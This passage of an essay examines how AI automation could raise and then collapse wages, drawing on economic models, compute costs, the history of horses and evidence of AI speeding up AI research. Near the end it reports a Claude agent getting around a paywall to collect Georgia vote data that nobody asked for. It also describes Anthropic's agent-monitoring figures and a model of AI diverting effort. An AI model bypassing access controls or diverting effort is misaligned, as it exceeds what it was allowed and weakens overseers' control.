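where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Wages rise while output grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks. In one of their examples, each worker has ten units of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, and σ is 0.2. Their formulas then give these results, with the wage before any automation set at 1:

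| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Until machines can do about 82 percent of the tasks, workers receive nearly all the gains, because every product still needs some human work and that work is scarce. Beyond that point, people crowd into the few tasks left, and the wage falls by 85 percent, back to its level before there were any machines, although output is still rising.

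This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. But firms would build more machines, which would make workers scarcer relative to machines and raise their pay, so Korinek and Suh also simulate a race between automation and investment. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by around 2 percent a year indefinitely. If machines can do everything after twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the twenty years are up, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases, with the parameters they chose, wages end up about 64 percent below where they started.

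In their fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks, but an endless supply of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make people scarce again. The result depends heavily on whether tasks that only people can do ever run out. The five and twenty years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about timing. They also hold general technology constant. If AI sped up invention, wages would start growing again after the fall.

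The American economy may still be on the rising part of the curve. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of national income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise the average wage. Some workers could still be worse off. Rising wages would not show that the peak is far away, just as the weavers' good years in the 1790s did not show what would follow.

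### How the cost of computing caps wages

Suppose an AI system needs ten hours of a chip's time to do one hour of an accountant's work, and a chip rents for $4 an hour. The AI does the work for $40, so no firm has a reason to pay an accountant more than $40 an hour for the same quality. If a is the number of chip-hours that replace one hour of work and c is the rent of a chip, then

wage ≤ a × c

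If better software cuts the ten chip-hours to five and the rent stays the same, the cap falls to $20. If new chip factories then push the rent down to $1, the cap falls to $5. But better software can also raise the rent, because each chip now earns more. If the rent doubles to $8 as the chip-hours fall by half, the cap stays at $40.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing keeps expanding. In this model, wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, and workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero. A small share need not leave workers poor. If the economy grew a hundredfold and their share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, their total income would still rise by two-thirds.

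### Comparative advantage when computing is scarce

One reply to Ricardo is that people would always have something to sell, even to a machine that is better at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should specialise in the work where it gives up the least. Chips that are checking contracts can't search for new drugs at the same time, so it may be better to leave the contracts to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people finding it worthwhile to trade with ants.

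The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how high the wage will be. Suppose an AI system can check 100 contracts an hour and a person can check five. An hour of the person's work saves the AI three minutes. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $2,000 in drug research, the person can earn up to $100. If it is worth $20, the person can earn at most $1. A firm also has to spend time instructing the person and checking the result, which could easily cost more than $1.

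The wage therefore depends on how scarce computing is. In his paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that computing may go to the work that limits growth, and that much of today's work "may never be automated", partly because, in his model, it matters little to growth. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe Restrepo's results as predictions about a world with abundant computing.

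Computing is not abundant yet. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching a human brain probably takes around 10^15. At that rate, the world's AI chips could do the thinking of about ten million people, compared with a global workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. If capacity doubled every year, it would match the workforce in about eight and a half years. Carlsmith thought the true figure for the brain could be a hundred times lower or higher, which would make the wait about two years or about fifteen.

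Physical work could take longer to automate, because seeing and moving need far more computing than arithmetic does. If physical tasks need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time and continue to earn a substantial share of national income.

Scarcity of this kind also tends to end, because companies have a reason to make more chips as long as each one earns more than it costs to make. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones later. *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, a forum post from GPT-4's early days, guesses that people will work alongside AI for 15 to 30 years before the economy can afford AI that fully replaces them. Nobody has a firm basis for such a number, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, since firms automate a job when doing so becomes cheaper than employing people, which may be long after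 it becomes possible.

### New tasks

Some economists expect AI to create new work for people, as railways and heavy industry did after 1850. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system seemed like a new job in 2023, for example, but people could already decide what they wanted, write it down, read a reply and judge whether to try again. The nineteenth century's new jobs went to people because no machine could read a drawing or keep accounts. AI with every basic human ability could do a new job as soon as anyone invented it.

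That objection assumes that if AI can do each step of a job, it can do the whole job. So far it often can't, which is why Patel still needs a human video editor. People may therefore do most new jobs for some years before AI takes them over. Whether people can make careers of these jobs depends on how fast AI learns them compared with how fast new ones appear.

People can also keep an income as their tasks run out if AI makes them much more productive at the tasks that remain. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) compares how fast the set of tasks that need a person shrinks with how fast the output of people doing those tasks grows. If the set of tasks shrinks faster than output grows, labour income falls towards zero.

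### Work reserved for people

Some people will want a human priest or nurse even if a machine could do the job, and a country can require its judges to be human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of them would keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible.

In their model, people stay scarce as long as the share of tasks reserved for them is larger than 1 / (1 + K/L), where K/L is capital per worker. With ten units of capital per worker, this threshold is one-eleventh of all tasks, and with a hundred units it is about 1 percent. So a rich economy with many machines could support high wages with few reserved tasks, provided that buyers accept no substitute for people in those tasks.

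That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because many people who prefer the human version of a service will switch if it becomes a hundred times more expensive than the machine version. The model also assumes that anyone can do the reserved work, but a former programmer may make a poor nurse, and an audience can only listen to so many live musicians. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of stars could earn ever more while most people's work loses its value.

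### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, whose role on farms had shrunk and then vanished when tractors came. The history of horses fits Korinek and Suh's curve well. American horses were still needed after railways arrived, because goods had to reach the station by cart. The number of horses and mules grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then trucks and tractors took over the remaining work, and the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.

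The horses also show the limits of comparative advantage. A horse in 1950 could still do useful ploughing, but the work was worth less than its hay and stable cost, so farmers stopped breeding horses.

People can own the machines that replace them and vote for pensions, which horses replaced by tractors could not do. The comparison with horses therefore works for the wages employers would offer, but not for what people would have to live on. It also leaves out that people are the customers, and the purpose of the economy is to supply them with goods.

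### Who owns the machines and who pays tax

In Korinek and Suh's example, the effect of full automation on a worker's income depends on how much capital the worker owns. At the peak wage, a worker earns 6.8 and each unit of capital earns about 0.13. After full automation, each earns 1. Total income rises from 8.2 to 11 for a worker who owns the average ten units of capital, but falls from 6.8 to 1 for a worker who owns none. A worker needs about 6.7 units, or two-thirds of the average, to break even. Most people own far less than that. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold roughly nine-tenths of all shares.

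Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, but many now depend heavily on taxing wages. If wages are 60 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on them raises 18 percent of national income. If the wage share falls to 30 percent, the same tax raises 9 percent. The government could replace the lost revenue with a tax of about 13 percent on the other 70 percent of income. That rate is not high, but capital can move abroad more easily than workers can. Ricardo opposed measures against machinery for this reason.

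Budget trouble could start while wages are still rising. According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), public services, like Baumol's haircuts, become more expensive when pay rises elsewhere, while automating them makes them cheaper. A government that is slow to automate its own work could face bigger bills for schools and hospitals while wages, which it taxes most heavily, shrink as a share of total income.

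Another option is to slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could raise wages considerably but reduce output. In the example above, stopping automation at 82 percent of tasks would keep the wage at its peak of 6.8 but produce about a quarter less than full automation would. Full automation would give everyone 11, but only if the government shared the output equally. A government could also own some of the capital. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982.

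Workers' power comes partly from being needed. Unlike the weavers, most workers today can vote and bargain together, but a strike would achieve nothing against an employer who didn't need the strikers. After full automation, people without capital would have to rely on their votes alone, so they would be in a stronger position if the rules on ownership and tax were already in place. Wages can also fall well before full automation if automation moves too fast, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which is another reason not to wait.

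### Looms did not design better looms

Nineteenth-century machines helped make other machines, as when machine tools cut parts for more precise machine tools. But a person had to think of each improvement. AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence. METR, which tests AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview about fifteen employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

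Benchmark scores alone give a figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's staff are confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. They also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is probably the most important finding for the future, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

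Anthropic also reports, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of this work with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of task, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. Using a model to grade its own role is a weakness, though a constant bias would matter less for the rise since February than for the 26 percent itself.

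Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October 2026, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's help had only kept progress on its old trend as other sources of improvement weakened. The two labs may also differ in how much they use AI or how they measure progress.

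If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled every year, three years would bring fourteen years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). METR's evidence supports a faster pace, but one year of data isn't enough to tell which of these paths AI is on, and the weak links in research could still slow progress. Either path would be too fast for the history of cotton to be a reliable guide to how quickly AI will improve.

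### AI systems act

A loom can injure a weaver, but neither looms nor salt can choose what to do. Companies now give AI agents goals and let them choose the steps. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude, working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. The records were aggregate totals, and Anthropic says Claude did not touch any voter's data.

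Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. In a later review of the agents' work, the company's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at the 50 or so that rank highest. These figures show how much of the supervision people have already handed to software, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

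METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The price histories of cloth and salt are no guide to that kind of risk, because neither product could escape its owner's control. Even if AI became as cheap as salt and every household shared the gains, people could still lose control of the systems that produced those gains.

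Economists have begun to model this risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI systems can divert some effort from useful work, which raises the chance of a loss that everyone shares. If the amount of AI is fixed, automating more tasks makes useful work more rewarding, so the systems divert less effort. But firms that automate successfully tend to buy more AI, and in the model the extra capacity can increase diversion again.
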